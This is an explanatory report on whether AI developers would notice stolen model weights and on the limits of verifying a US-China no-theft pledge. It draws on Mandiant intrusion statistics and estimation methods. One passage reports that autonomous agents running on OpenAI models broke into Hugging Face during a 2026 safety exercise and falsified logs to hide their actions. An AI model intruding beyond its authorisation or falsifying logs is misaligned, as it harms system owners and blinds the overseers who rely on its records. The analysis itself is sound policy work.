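# Would AI developers know if their models were stolen? Intrusion data and the limits of verifying a no-theft pledge

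## What a no-theft pledge is and who would notice a violation

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal, or help others steal, AI models and the secrets behind them. The idea comes up mainly in relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They made each other a similar promise about company secrets in 2015, but neither appears to have published one about AI models.

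A no-theft pledge would be worth little if nobody could tell when a theft had broken it. Arms-control negotiators try to meet a standard called effective verification, under which the other parties should detect a significant violation early enough to keep the violator from benefiting. The nature of AI models makes that standard hard to meet.

### What a thief could take

The most concentrated value at an AI developer is in a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Producing them takes months of work and enormous computing power, but the result is a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, or retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards.

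Code is another target: the programs that train a model, and the ones that serve it cheaply to millions of users. Then there are training methods, meaning what the staff have learned about which data to use, which settings work and which promising ideas turn out to fail. Some of this sits in documents. Some of it sits in people's heads, and an employee who changes jobs or talks to the wrong person can carry it out of the building without touching a computer. (Distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers, needs no break-in at all. The drafters of a pledge would have to decide whether to count it as theft.)

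All of this is copying, so nothing goes missing. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights, the developer still has them and the model goes on answering customers. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing uranium by measuring a country's stock and comparing the result with its books, but a similar check of the developer's weights would not reveal the theft.

People can therefore notice the theft only through its traces, such as a login from an unusual place, a large flow of data to an unfamiliar address, or a tool that the intruder forgot to delete. The amount of evidence depends on what is stolen. Weights are large files, so exfiltration (moving data out of the victim's systems) produces a lot of traffic unless the thief transfers them slowly or carries them out on a drive. Code is much smaller, and engineers copy it every day for work. Someone who reveals a training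 method in conversation leaves no technical trace.

Intruders can also tamper with the traces they leave. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

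### An invented intrusion

Suppose that on 3 March an intruder logs in to an AI developer's network with a contractor's password. This is an intrusion, which means any unauthorised access, whether or not the intruder takes anything. On 10 March the intruder reaches the servers that hold the weights of the company's newest model. Between 18 and 24 March the intruder copies the weights out in small pieces that look like routine backups, which disrupts nothing and prompts no complaints. On 2 June a foreign company that rents out servers finds the files while clearing a machine whose customer has stopped paying, and telephones the developer.

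The dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's first access and the detection of the intrusion, is 91 days in this case. The detection source is whoever found the intrusion first. Here that was an outside party, so analysts would record the source as external. If the developer's own staff had questioned the strange backups on 20 March, the source would have been internal, the dwell time would have been 17 days, and the staff might have cut off the transfer halfway. Occasionally the attacker is the source, as when a criminal gang sends a ransom demand, but a spy service has no reason to send one.

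Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody detects, so an average dwell time leaves out every intruder who wasn't caught. If the server company had wiped the machine without examining it, the case would not appear in any statistics.

A developer can also detect an intrusion without learning whether anything was stolen. Suppose the developer keeps its network records for 60 days, so by 2 June the records from March are gone. If the caller had reported only a suspicious connection, and not the files themselves, the developer would know that someone had been inside but might never learn whether they had taken the weights. It then might not be able to tell whether the pledge had been broken, because an intrusion alone might not violate a pledge against theft.

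Establishing who carried out the intrusion, known as attribution, can take even longer. The customer who rented the server gave a false name, and investigators may never get further than that. Or by autumn they may have matched the intruder's tools to a group they have seen before, and an intelligence agency may have linked that group to a ministry.

The copying ended on 24 March, 70 days before the telephone call. The thief could have been running the model throughout that time, and even if the copied file were recovered, nobody could be confident that no other copies existed. Even when a theft is discovered, it may be too late for effective verification.

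### From notice to complaint

Before a government can complain that another state has broken its pledge, someone has to notice the theft and trace it to that state, and the government has to learn of it. Each of these steps can fail separately. The tracing has to distinguish a state's theft from a criminal gang's, since a gang acting alone breaks the law but not the pledge. The government may not learn of the theft because a company whose best model was stolen may stay silent, worried about how customers and investors would react.

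Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group who specialises in China and technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system obliging big AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could alert each other. They would then have to agree, he said, on a threshold for notifying the other side. He had runaway AI systems in mind more than espionage, but a government likewise cannot protest about a theft that the victim has not reported, unless it learns of the theft from another source.

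Governments also don't always speak up about what they know. Before meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said that he would not raise the spying allegations around Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed afterwards that the subject had not come up. The allegations are unproven. China's foreign ministry has called them groundless, and Nvidia has said that its board has no reason to believe anyone compromised company secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Still, Trump left a very prominent espionage allegation out of a summit,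 and he could do the same with a stolen model.

Investigators cannot trace a theft that nobody has noticed, and no government can complain about it. Suppose a state steals from AI developers ten times and the developers notice three of the thefts. If governments learn of thefts only from the developers, they can complain about three at most, and about fewer if investigators cannot trace one of them or a company does not report it. Better forensics or a faster hotline would not help with the other seven. On this reasoning, which can be called the ceiling argument, the self-detection rate sets an upper limit on how well anyone could verify the pledge. That rate is the share of all intrusions, found or not, that victims discover for themselves.

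Part of the argument is close to a truism, since nobody complains about a theft that nobody knows of. But the premise that governments depend on victims to notice thefts could be wrong. In the invented case, the developer missed the intrusion and a server company found it. Security firms, cloud providers and police forces can all discover a theft from someone else by chance. An intelligence agency may even read the thief's communications and learn who did it before the victim knows that anything has happened.

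The undetected share, *u*, is the share of all intrusions that nobody on the defending side ever finds. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that someone on the defending side, victim or not, notices a given violation within a stated time. If outsiders find many of the thefts that victims miss, *p* can be well above the chance that victims would notice on their own, and the ceiling is higher than the argument suggests. If outsiders mostly find thefts that the victims were about to find anyway, the ceiling stays roughly the same. Reasoning alone can't show which of these is true, but the record of actual intrusions might.

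### Where the US–China talks stand

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In September, after a second summit in Washington, both governments published short descriptions of what they had agreed. The American one, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), covers a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" (the Trump administration's name for AI) and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The Chinese one, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same two items. Neither includes anything about model theft, although theft was already an issue. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation despite accusations of AI theft.

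Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether a stolen model could count as an "incident" when he spoke to the news agency AFP for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and nobody has publicly answered. Specialists' expectations suggest that it would not. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage, whether physical or economic, for example if an AI system accidentally launched a cyberattack and a hospital had to shut down. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A spy who secretly copies a file of weights with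 ordinary hacking tools would not cause that kind of shutdown and fits neither of Sisson's categories. The channel had not started operating as of mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA.

The November meetings did not change this. On 10 November, Bessent described an agenda of sharing methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in command and alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains nothing else on AI. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with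 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent added that both presidents want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that even that understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

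The published AI passages from September, the Chinese account of the November meeting and the officials' reported remarks contain no commitment against model theft. The leaders may have exchanged assurances in private, but a wronged government would then have no public commitment to cite.

One November text does deal with theft, but China has not signed it. The State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. In it, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, agree to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology where a loss could seriously endanger national security, VOA reported. Unlike a no-theft pledge, which would bind the potential thief, the declaration commits its signatories to guard against theft by others.

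Triolo has suggested going further with China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him proposing a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would draw red lines around several dangers, including model theft. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, reply that this "exceeds what can be reasonably hoped for" in the next phase. They want specialists from both sides to compare notes on testing and reducing technical risks, without bargaining, and would leave red lines until a gradual process has built a minimum of trust. Later comments were similarly cautious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported, and Chan told AFP that an arms control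 treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The precedent that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend following also shows why a no-theft pledge is a harder case than the subjects they would start with. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and neither made it conditional on the other's. The two governments could perhaps treat theft by outsiders the same way, since both have reason to keep powerful AI models away from criminals and terrorists. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep them from non-state actors. But a government whose companies are behind gives up a quick way to catch up when it promises not to steal models itself, and if it expects nobody to notice a violation, it has little reason of its own to keep the promise.

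## Incident-response reports: how long intruders stay and who finds them

A company that discovers an intruder in its network often hires specialists to find out how the intruder got in, what they took and whether they have gone. Security firms call this work incident response, and several publish yearly statistics on their cases. There are too few leading AI developers for useful statistics on them alone, so this section starts with figures for companies in general.

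Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, has published such figures since 2010 in an annual report called M-Trends. The latest edition came out on 23 March 2026, according to Google's *The M-Trends 2026 report* (2026). Each edition is named for the year it comes out but covers the year before, so the 2026 edition covers 2025.

### How Mandiant compiles its figures

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that the company's investigators identified between 1 January and 31 December 2025. Mandiant reports the volume of work as more than 500,000 hours, and its percentages suggest that there were more than 400 investigations. One industry made up 0.2% of them, and a single case out of 400 or fewer would round to at least 0.3%. With that many cases, chance alone should rarely move a share near 50% by more than about five points.

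Selection bias is a bigger concern than chance because the sample consists of Mandiant's customers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) acknowledged that this probably skews the figures. A company that learns of an intruder from someone else is less likely to trust itself with the investigation, so it calls in Mandiant, while one that caught the intruder itself may feel able to investigate alone. If Mandiant is right, victims find a larger share of discovered intrusions than its figures suggest. Its percentages and dwell times also cover only intrusions that were discovered.

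Dwell time runs from the first evidence of compromise, as the 2018 edition words it, until somebody detects the intruder. It doesn't include the days investigators then spend removing the intruder or working out what was taken.

Published dwell times probably understate the longest stays, because the start date of an intrusion is often uncertain. Mandiant could not establish how the intruder got in for 34% of the 2024 intrusions in its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), and took this as a sign of gaps in its clients' logs and detection tools. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, warned in the launch post for *M-Trends 2026* that companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot see the beginning of long intrusions. In the invented case of the developer and the server company, the developer kept its records for 60 days. If the intruder had stayed connected all spring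 and those records had been the only evidence, the earliest trace would have dated from 3 April. An investigator might then have recorded a dwell time of 60 days when the true figure was 91.

Mandiant classes a detection as internal if the victim's own staff or security software found the intruder, and as external otherwise. Recent editions of its report count notices from attackers separately from notices from outside parties such as police, security companies and business partners.

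Some cases fit these definitions badly. If a developer pays an outside firm to monitor its network around the clock and that firm reports a strange login, an analyst could reasonably credit the detection to either the victim or an outsider. The percentages therefore make the two categories look more distinct than they are. Which category the analyst chooses matters little for a no-theft pledge, since someone on the defending side has noticed the login either way.

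### What Mandiant found in 2025

The table sets the results for 2025 beside those for 2024. The 2024 medians also appear in Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*.

| Who found the intrusion | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 43% | 52% | 10 days | 9 days |
| Outside party | 43% | 34% | 26 days | 26 days |
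| Attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 days | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 100% | 11 days | 14 days |

Mandiant also gives a median of 25 days for external notification in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In 2024 that category combined notifications from outside parties with those from attackers. If it still does, the new figure is hard to reconcile with Mandiant's other figures. The outside parties' median did not change, the attackers' rose by only two days, and attackers made up a larger share of the combined group than before. For the combined median to be 25 days, almost no attacker could have announced an intrusion between one week and 25 days after getting in. That is possible but odd, and Mandiant calls the increase significant without explaining it. The median of 26 days for outside parties alone is safer to use.

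In the table, the median intrusion had gone unnoticed for nine days when the victim found it and 26 days when an outsider reported it. Outsiders' cases ran longer mostly because they were a different kind of case, not because outsiders are slow. An outsider can be the first to notice an intruder only if the victim hasn't noticed yet, and many of these intruders had evidently got past the alarms that catch others in the first week or so. This bears on the ceiling argument, the claim that nobody can verify a no-theft pledge better than victims can notice thefts. If outsiders were only reporting intrusions that victims were about to find anyway, those intrusions should not have lasted so much longer. The figures don't show how many of the victims would have found the intruder eventually.

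The length of intrusions varied widely around the overall median. In Mandiant's 2025 figures, 41.5% of intrusions were detected within a week and another 20.1% within a month. A further 26.7% lasted between one and six months, and 11.6% lasted longer, a few of them for more than five years. The thief in the invented case finished copying the weights three weeks after getting in, and 38% of the intruders in 2025 had at least a month.

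Spies went undetected for much longer, with a median dwell time of 122 days in the cases that Mandiant judged to be espionage. Half of the spies who were eventually caught had therefore been inside for four months or more. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to long-running espionage and to North Korean IT workers, whose cases also had a median of 122 days.

Spies stay hidden partly by doing little that looks unusual. According to Mandiant, they use the administrative tools already on the victim's machines, write as little malware as possible and delete their traces. Some set up in places where ordinary security software cannot run. Kutscher points to routers and the devices that let employees connect from home, which have little storage and so preserve little evidence. The shorter executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), gives an average stay of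 393 days in cases that involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, or hidden program that lets an intruder come and go.

In the North Korean cases, workers apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities, and the employer gives them a laptop and a password, so they don't need to break in. Their main purpose is to earn money for the regime, and several kept their jobs for more than a year before anyone realised. Of the cases in Mandiant's figures, these are the closest to a spy employed by the company, and an AI developer that hires quickly and remotely could plausibly hire such a worker too.

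The 122 days show that a capable intruder who avoids attention can often stay inside an ordinary company for months, far longer than the invented thief needed. But the figure isn't a forecast for a theft of weights. Many spies stay because they want to keep collecting new e-mail, while a thief who wants one set of files can leave as soon as the transfer is done. The transfer is also more conspicuous than reading e-mail. A weights theft might therefore be discovered faster than typical espionage, or the thief might be gone before anyone looks.

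Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations and classified the other 60% as "no observed data theft". Some of the intruders in that 60% surely took nothing, because somebody stopped them early or they wanted something else, but others may have copied files and wiped the logs.

### The trend since 2011

Mandiant has published comparable figures for every year since 2011. The table gives a selection, and its external column includes notices from attackers.

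| Year of the cases | Median dwell time | Found internally | Found externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% | 94% |
| 2013 | 229 days | 33% | 67% |
| 2015 | 146 days | 47% | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 days | 62% | 38% |
| 2019 | 56 days | 47% | 53% |
| 2021 | 21 days | 53% | 47% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | 63% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | 54% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% | 57% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | 48% |

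Median dwell time fell almost every year until 2023. Mandiant described the 2024 increase as the first since M-Trends began, although its own series rose from 99 days in 2016 to 101 in 2017. The share of intrusions that victims find themselves rose steeply from a very low level, but since 2015 it has fluctuated between 37% and 62% with no clear trend. Between 2015 and 2025, median dwell time fell by nine-tenths, while the share that victims found themselves rose from 47% to 52%.

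When the internal share reached 62% in 2017, Mandiant suggested that companies in general might be getting better at detection. Two years later it was back at 47%. In *M-Trends 2020* (2020), Mandiant considered it unlikely that companies had got worse, and suggested that police and security firms were sending more warnings and that disclosure norms and compliance rules had changed. This seems right, and it means the internal share alone is a poor measure of how well companies detect intrusions. If outside parties report more intrusions and victims are as good at detection as before, the victims' share of discoveries falls even though more intruders are caught.

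Dwell time can mislead in a similar way. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the median rose from 106 days in 2016 to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the rise to national police forces, which had begun notifying more victims and had uncovered attacks that were already old. The statistic got worse even though defenders were finding more intrusions. A falling median could likewise mean that defenders have become quicker, or that they have stopped finding the old, well-hidden intrusions, which then drop out of the data.

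Stays of more than six months have become rarer among the cases Mandiant sees, falling from 32% in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025. But detection has sped up least for spies. The median stay for detected spies in 2025 was 122 days, longer than the median for all intruders in 2016 and not far below the one for 2015.

### How much ransomware matters

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the criminals who use it eventually have to announce themselves. Spies don't, so the figures for all intrusions could overstate how quickly people notice a quiet theft. Removing the ransomware cases would show how much they affect the figures.

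Attackers were the first to notify the victim in 44% of the ransomware cases of 2025, according to Mandiant's executive edition. Victims found 41% of them and outside parties 15%. The full report puts cases in which intruders deployed ransomware, or tried to, at 13% of all investigations. Call that share *r*. If victims found 52% of all cases and 41% of the ransomware cases, then they found the following percentage of the rest:

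(52 − 41*r*) / (1 − *r*) = (52 − 5.33) / 0.87 ≈ 53.6

The same arithmetic gives about 37% for outside parties and 9.5% for attackers. Taking out ransomware raises the victims' share by less than two points. The result hardly depends on *r*, because 41% and 52% are fairly close together. In 2024, ransomware-related intrusions made up 21% of Mandiant's cases, and using that share with the other 2025 figures gives a victims' share of 55%.

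Mandiant made this adjustment itself in *M-Trends 2024* (2024), which reported that victims found 46% of all intrusions in 2023, 50% of those that didn't involve ransomware, and 30% of those that did. These figures are consistent if ransomware made up about a fifth of intrusions, close to the share Mandiant published for the following year. Excluding ransomware again changes the share found by victims by only a few percentage points.

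Attackers still announced 9.5% of the cases without ransomware, probably because some criminals copy data and threaten to publish it without locking any files. Such cases made up 10% of all investigations in 2025. Excluding every case that an attacker announced gives a closer approximation of a thief who never makes contact. In the remaining cases, victims made about 60% of the discoveries and outside parties made about 40%. The claim that victims' own detection sets the limit on verification therefore already looks doubtful, at least for companies in general. The true contribution of outsiders is somewhat smaller than 40%, because some victims would have found the intruder later without them.

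Ransomware also shortens the median dwell time, but Mandiant's distribution limits how large that effect can be. Even if the ransomware cases were the shortest 13% of all cases, removing them would move the median only to the 56.5th percentile of the original distribution. Since 61.6% of all cases lasted 30 days or less, the new median would still be under a month, and interpolating between the published figures puts it near 23 days. Removing every extortion case, 23% of the total, could raise it to about 30 days at most. Ransomware therefore explains little of the gap between the overall median of 14 days and the 122 days for spies.

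It can't explain much of the long decline either. Applying the same extreme assumption to 2024, when ransomware was more common, also gives a median below a month, compared with 205 days for all cases in 2014. Either defenders have become much quicker or Mandiant's caseload has changed in some other way, such as by including more thefts by criminals who work fast and don't care about staying hidden. The published figures don't show which.

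The cases left after the adjustment still include spies, fraudsters, dishonest employees and intruders whose purpose is unknown, so the victims' share of 54% could be quite wrong for the spies. If, for illustration, 15% of all the 2025 cases were espionage and victims found one in five of those, they would have to find 58% of the others to reach the overall figure of 52%. If they found half of the espionage cases, they would have to find 52% of the others. Both scenarios are plausible. Spies' long dwell times suggest the lower detection rate, since an intruder who stays for four months has evaded the victim's alarms many times, but dwell times don't show who finally found the spies.

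### Why other reports give different numbers

Other companies publish reports of this kind, and their figures can differ widely from Mandiant's. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the confirmed data breaches in the 2026 edition of the annual report by Verizon, the American telecoms company, according to Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan*. Mandiant's share for 2025 was 13%. The two companies' figures are much closer for attackers who got in by exploiting a software flaw, which happened in 31% of Verizon's breaches and 32% of the Mandiant cases where investigators could establish the route.

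The difference comes mainly from what each company counts. Verizon counts confirmed breaches, many of which are ordinary crime. Mandiant counts its investigations of targeted attacks for paying clients, including intrusions in which nobody could confirm a theft. A company that needs help with a suspected spy is presumably more likely to call Mandiant than a small firm hit by ransomware.

If ransomware made up 48% of Mandiant's cases, as it does of Verizon's, and the detection rates for each type of case stayed the same, victims would find 48% of intrusions, outsiders would find 26%, and attackers would announce the other 26%. The attackers' share would nearly double and outsiders would seem less useful, even if every victim and police force behaved as before. Someone comparing the two reports might wrongly attribute the difference to the quality of the defences.

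The British security firm Sophos draws on another group of victims. Its *2025 年版ソフォスアクティブアドバーサリーレポート* (2025), the Japanese edition of its Active Adversary Report, explains that its statistics originally covered clients of its incident-response service and later added customers of its managed-detection service, who pay Sophos to watch their networks all the time. Because someone is already watching when an intruder enters one of those networks, adding them should shorten the typical dwell time, and a reader who missed the change could mistake it for progress by companies in general. A large AI developer that watches its own systems day and night may have more in common with these customers than with Mandiant's clients, although the intruders it faces are probably more skilled.

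Reports can also be confusing because they use different averages. Mandiant uses the median to limit the effect of a few extreme cases. IBM's annual study of what data breaches cost companies has traditionally used the mean, which a few intrusions lasting years can pull far above the typical case. If nine intruders stay for 10 days each and one stays for 1,000, the median is 10 days and the mean is 109. Both figures are correct, but the one long stay may be the case that matters for a no-theft pledge.

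All of these publishers sell security products or services. Google's launch page for M-Trends 2025 advertises Mandiant's services, and the executive edition of M-Trends 2026 advises readers to hire people to test their defenses by simulating attacks, which is a service Mandiant sells. Verizon, IBM and Palo Alto Networks also sell security services, and Palo Alto's Unit 42 team reports on its own incident-response cases. Elastio, which opened a blog post with the 48% figure from Verizon's report, sells help with recovering from ransomware.

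None of this means that vendors made the numbers up. A vendor trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to report that dwell times fell from 416 days to 10, and Mandiant disclosed the weakness in its own sample. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which results vendors put in headlines, which categories they choose and what they leave unpublished. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the case files describe paying clients. Sophos, however, announced with its fifth annual report that it would release its 2024 dataset to the public, so other researchers can sort that year's cases themselves.

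## What incident-response figures leave out

Mandiant's figures cover only intruders who were detected. The median dwell time of 14 days for 2025 would be the same whether those were nearly all of that year's intruders or one in ten. Undetected intruders matter for a no-theft pledge because they probably include many of the most careful spies.

### How the median can fall while more intruders get away

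Suppose ten intruders break into ten companies one year, and somebody eventually finds nine of them. There are ten more intrusions of the same kinds the next year, and the only difference is that the four most patient intruders have learned to delete their traces, so nobody ever finds them.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Days until a victim found the intruder | 4, 8, 12, 30 | 4, 8, 12, 30 |
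| Days until an outsider found the intruder | 20, 60, 90, 150, 300 | 20 |
| Intruders nobody found | 1 | 5 |
| Median dwell time, found cases | 30 days | 12 days |
| Victims' share of found cases | 44% | 80% |
| Victims' share of all intrusions | 40% | 40% |

Detection figures can appear to improve while more intruders go undetected. If victims found four in ten intruders in both periods, no faster in the second, and the undetected share rose from 10% to 50%, a security firm could still truthfully report that the median time to detection had dropped from 30 days to 12 and that victims now made 80% of the discoveries.

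Something similar could explain part of the fall in Mandiant's median since 2011, but probably not all of it. Among the 2018 cases in Mandiant's data, 15% lasted a week or less and 16% lasted between 8 and 30 days. In 2025 those shares were 41.5% and 20.1%, so there were about twice as many cases in the shorter group as in the longer one. If the only change had been that intrusions of more than a month dropped out of the data, the two groups would still be about the same size.

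Dwell-time figures also depend on which of the discovered cases a firm handles. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 selected cases from November 2024 to October 2025, almost the same period as Mandiant's latest figures, and gives a median dwell time of three days. Of these cases, 84% came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and in 69% Sophos was already monitoring the victim's network. The median was two days for the monitored networks and five for the clients who called in its incident responders.

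### From found cases to all cases

The self-detection rate depends on two numbers. Let *N* be the number of intrusions in a year and *u* the undetected share. Then *N*(1 − *u*) intrusions come to light. (A ransom note counts here, since the victim then knows.) If victims find a share *s* of those, they find *sN*(1 − *u*) intrusions in all, and dividing by *N* gives

self-detection rate = *s*(1 − *u*)

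In the invented example, this is 0.44 × 0.9 in the first year and 0.80 × 0.5 in the second, both about 40%. Mandiant's *s* for 2025 was 52%.

| Undetected share *u* | Share of all intrusions that victims find | Share that comes to light at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 100% |
| 50% | 26% | 50% |
| 90% | 5.2% | 10% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The values of *u* are illustrations, and Mandiant's 52% is equally compatible with all three.

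Victims detect even fewer intrusions promptly. In 2025, half of the intrusions they discovered themselves took them more than nine days to find. They would therefore have found only about 26% of all intrusions within nine days if *u* were zero, and 13% if *u* were 50%.

The undetected share also differs between kinds of intruder, so an average over all of them could be badly wrong for spies. Suppose that criminals carry out 80 of every 100 intrusions and defenders miss 10% of those, while spies carry out the other 20 and defenders miss 90%. Defenders then miss 26 of the 100 intrusions, including 18 of the 20 by spies. They find 72 intrusions by criminals and two by spies, so a statistician working from the found cases would put espionage at under 3% of intrusions when the true share is 20%. The victims' share *s* would describe almost only criminal intrusions.

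For the same reason, changes in how much espionage investigators see are hard to interpret. Mandiant classed 16% of the threat clusters it observed in 2025 as espionage groups, up from 8% in 2024. A threat cluster is activity that analysts group together because it seems to come from one actor. Spying may have increased in 2025, or investigators may have caught more of the spying that was already going on.

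### Whether victims' own detection is a ceiling

Since *u* can't be less than zero, *s*(1 − *u*) can't be more than *s*. Victims working alone might still find more than 52% of intrusions, because a warning from someone else ends the victim's chance to make the discovery.

In the invented case, a server company telephoned the AI developer on 2 June. Suppose the developer had planned an audit for September that would have exposed the misuse of the contractor's password. An analyst would still record an external detection after 91 days, and the September discovery would never happen. Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks, in which several events could end a wait but the data contain only the one that came first. The same problem arises when a patient in a cancer study dies of a heart attack, so nobody learns how the cancer would have developed.

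Someone other than the victim was first in 48% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, counting attackers' own announcements. Let *a* be the share of those cases that the victim would have found later without help. The share of all intrusions that victims would eventually find alone is then

(0.52 + 0.48*a*)(1 − *u*)

This equals the self-detection rate from the table if *a* is zero, and the share of all intrusions that ever come to light if *a* is one. If *u* is 50%, victims would find between 26% and 50% of intrusions on their own, depending on *a*. If *u* is 20% and *a* is one half, they would find 61%, which is more than the supposed maximum of 52%. The 52% figure is a guaranteed maximum only if *u* is at least 48%, and nobody has shown that it is.

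The higher *a* is, the less outsiders add, though bringing a discovery forward could still be valuable when a pledge requires detection in time.

Dwell times give a hint about *a*. In Mandiant's figures, intrusions found by outsiders last much longer than those found by victims. This wouldn't happen if the chances of discovery were the same on every day of every intrusion. If victims had a 5% chance each day and outsiders had a 3% chance, for example, victims would find more of the intrusions, but both groups of cases would last equally long on average, because the victim would be as likely to have found a case that ended on day 100 as one that ended on day 3.

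One explanation is that outsiders become more likely to detect an intrusion over time, as stolen data turns up for sale or police seize a server. In that case, victims might eventually have found most of the same intruders themselves, and *a* would be high. Alternatively, the intruders who got past the victim's alarms might have continued to evade them, and *a* would be low. The second explanation seems more likely for spies, but both fit the published figures.

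### Intrusions that have not come to light yet

Some intrusions are missing from the latest figures only because they are recent. Mandiant groups cases by the year it investigated them, so an intrusion that began in October 2025 and goes unnoticed for a year will appear in the 2026 figures at the earliest.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example, a series of intrusions at American law firms, software providers and other companies that Mandiant investigated from March 2025. Mandiant attributed them to groups with suspected links to China. The average stay of 393 days for the BRICKSTORM backdoor comes from these cases. An intrusion of that length discovered in March 2025 would have begun in February 2024, so it would have been under way for most of 2024 but missing from that year's data.

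If the number of long intrusions stays the same from year to year, this delay barely distorts the annual figures, because old cases surface at about the rate that new ones begin. When the number is growing, though, the figures understate it. Suppose that every stealthy intrusion lasts 400 days and that 10 begin in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The data for 2025 would include about 19 of them, nearly all from 2024, and none of the 40 that began that year. A state that stepped up its theft of AI models after signing a pledge could seem to be keeping its word for a year or more.

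Insurers have a similar difficulty with accidents that have happened but have not yet led to a claim. They call these losses "incurred but not reported" and estimate them from past delays. Analysts could estimate undiscovered intrusions the same way. If a quarter of long intrusions are usually found within a year, they could multiply the number found in that time by four. But this works only if delays haven't changed, and it leaves out intrusions that nobody ever finds.

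### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists who can't count every fish in a lake can still estimate how many they missed. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, and later they catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably contained about 60% of all the fish. This is called capture–recapture. Its simplest formula is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) derives in this way:

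*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *n*₁₂ is the number of fish in both. The formula assumes that every fish is equally likely to be caught.

Lists of intrusions could replace the catches. Suppose that victims find 60 intrusions in a year and outsiders independently find 40, with 24 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two lists together contain 76 different intrusions, which leaves 24 that nobody found, so *u* would be 24%.

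This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an intrusion on one list is as likely as any other to be on the second. But some intrusions are harder to detect than others. Suppose another 100 intrusions that year were so quiet that neither victims nor outsiders could have found them. The lists would be the same and the formula would still give 100, but the true total would be 200 and *u* would be 62%. The method would miss the quietest intruders, who matter most for a pledge.

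Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose there are really 100 intrusions, and outsiders stop investigating 12 of the 24 shared cases because the victims have already announced them. The outsiders' list shrinks to 28 and the overlap to 12, so the formula gives 140.

However many data sources an analyst combines, the cases that all of them missed remain unobservable, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), a paper on disease surveillance, points out. Estimating how many there are generally requires assumptions about how the sources are related, which the data can't confirm. The paper's approach relies on an "anchor stream", a source that researchers design to be independent of the others. For intrusions, that might mean picking companies at random and searching their networks thoroughly, whether or not anybody suspected a breach.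 The search would have to be reliable, though, and a spy who had evaded the company's staff might also evade the searchers.

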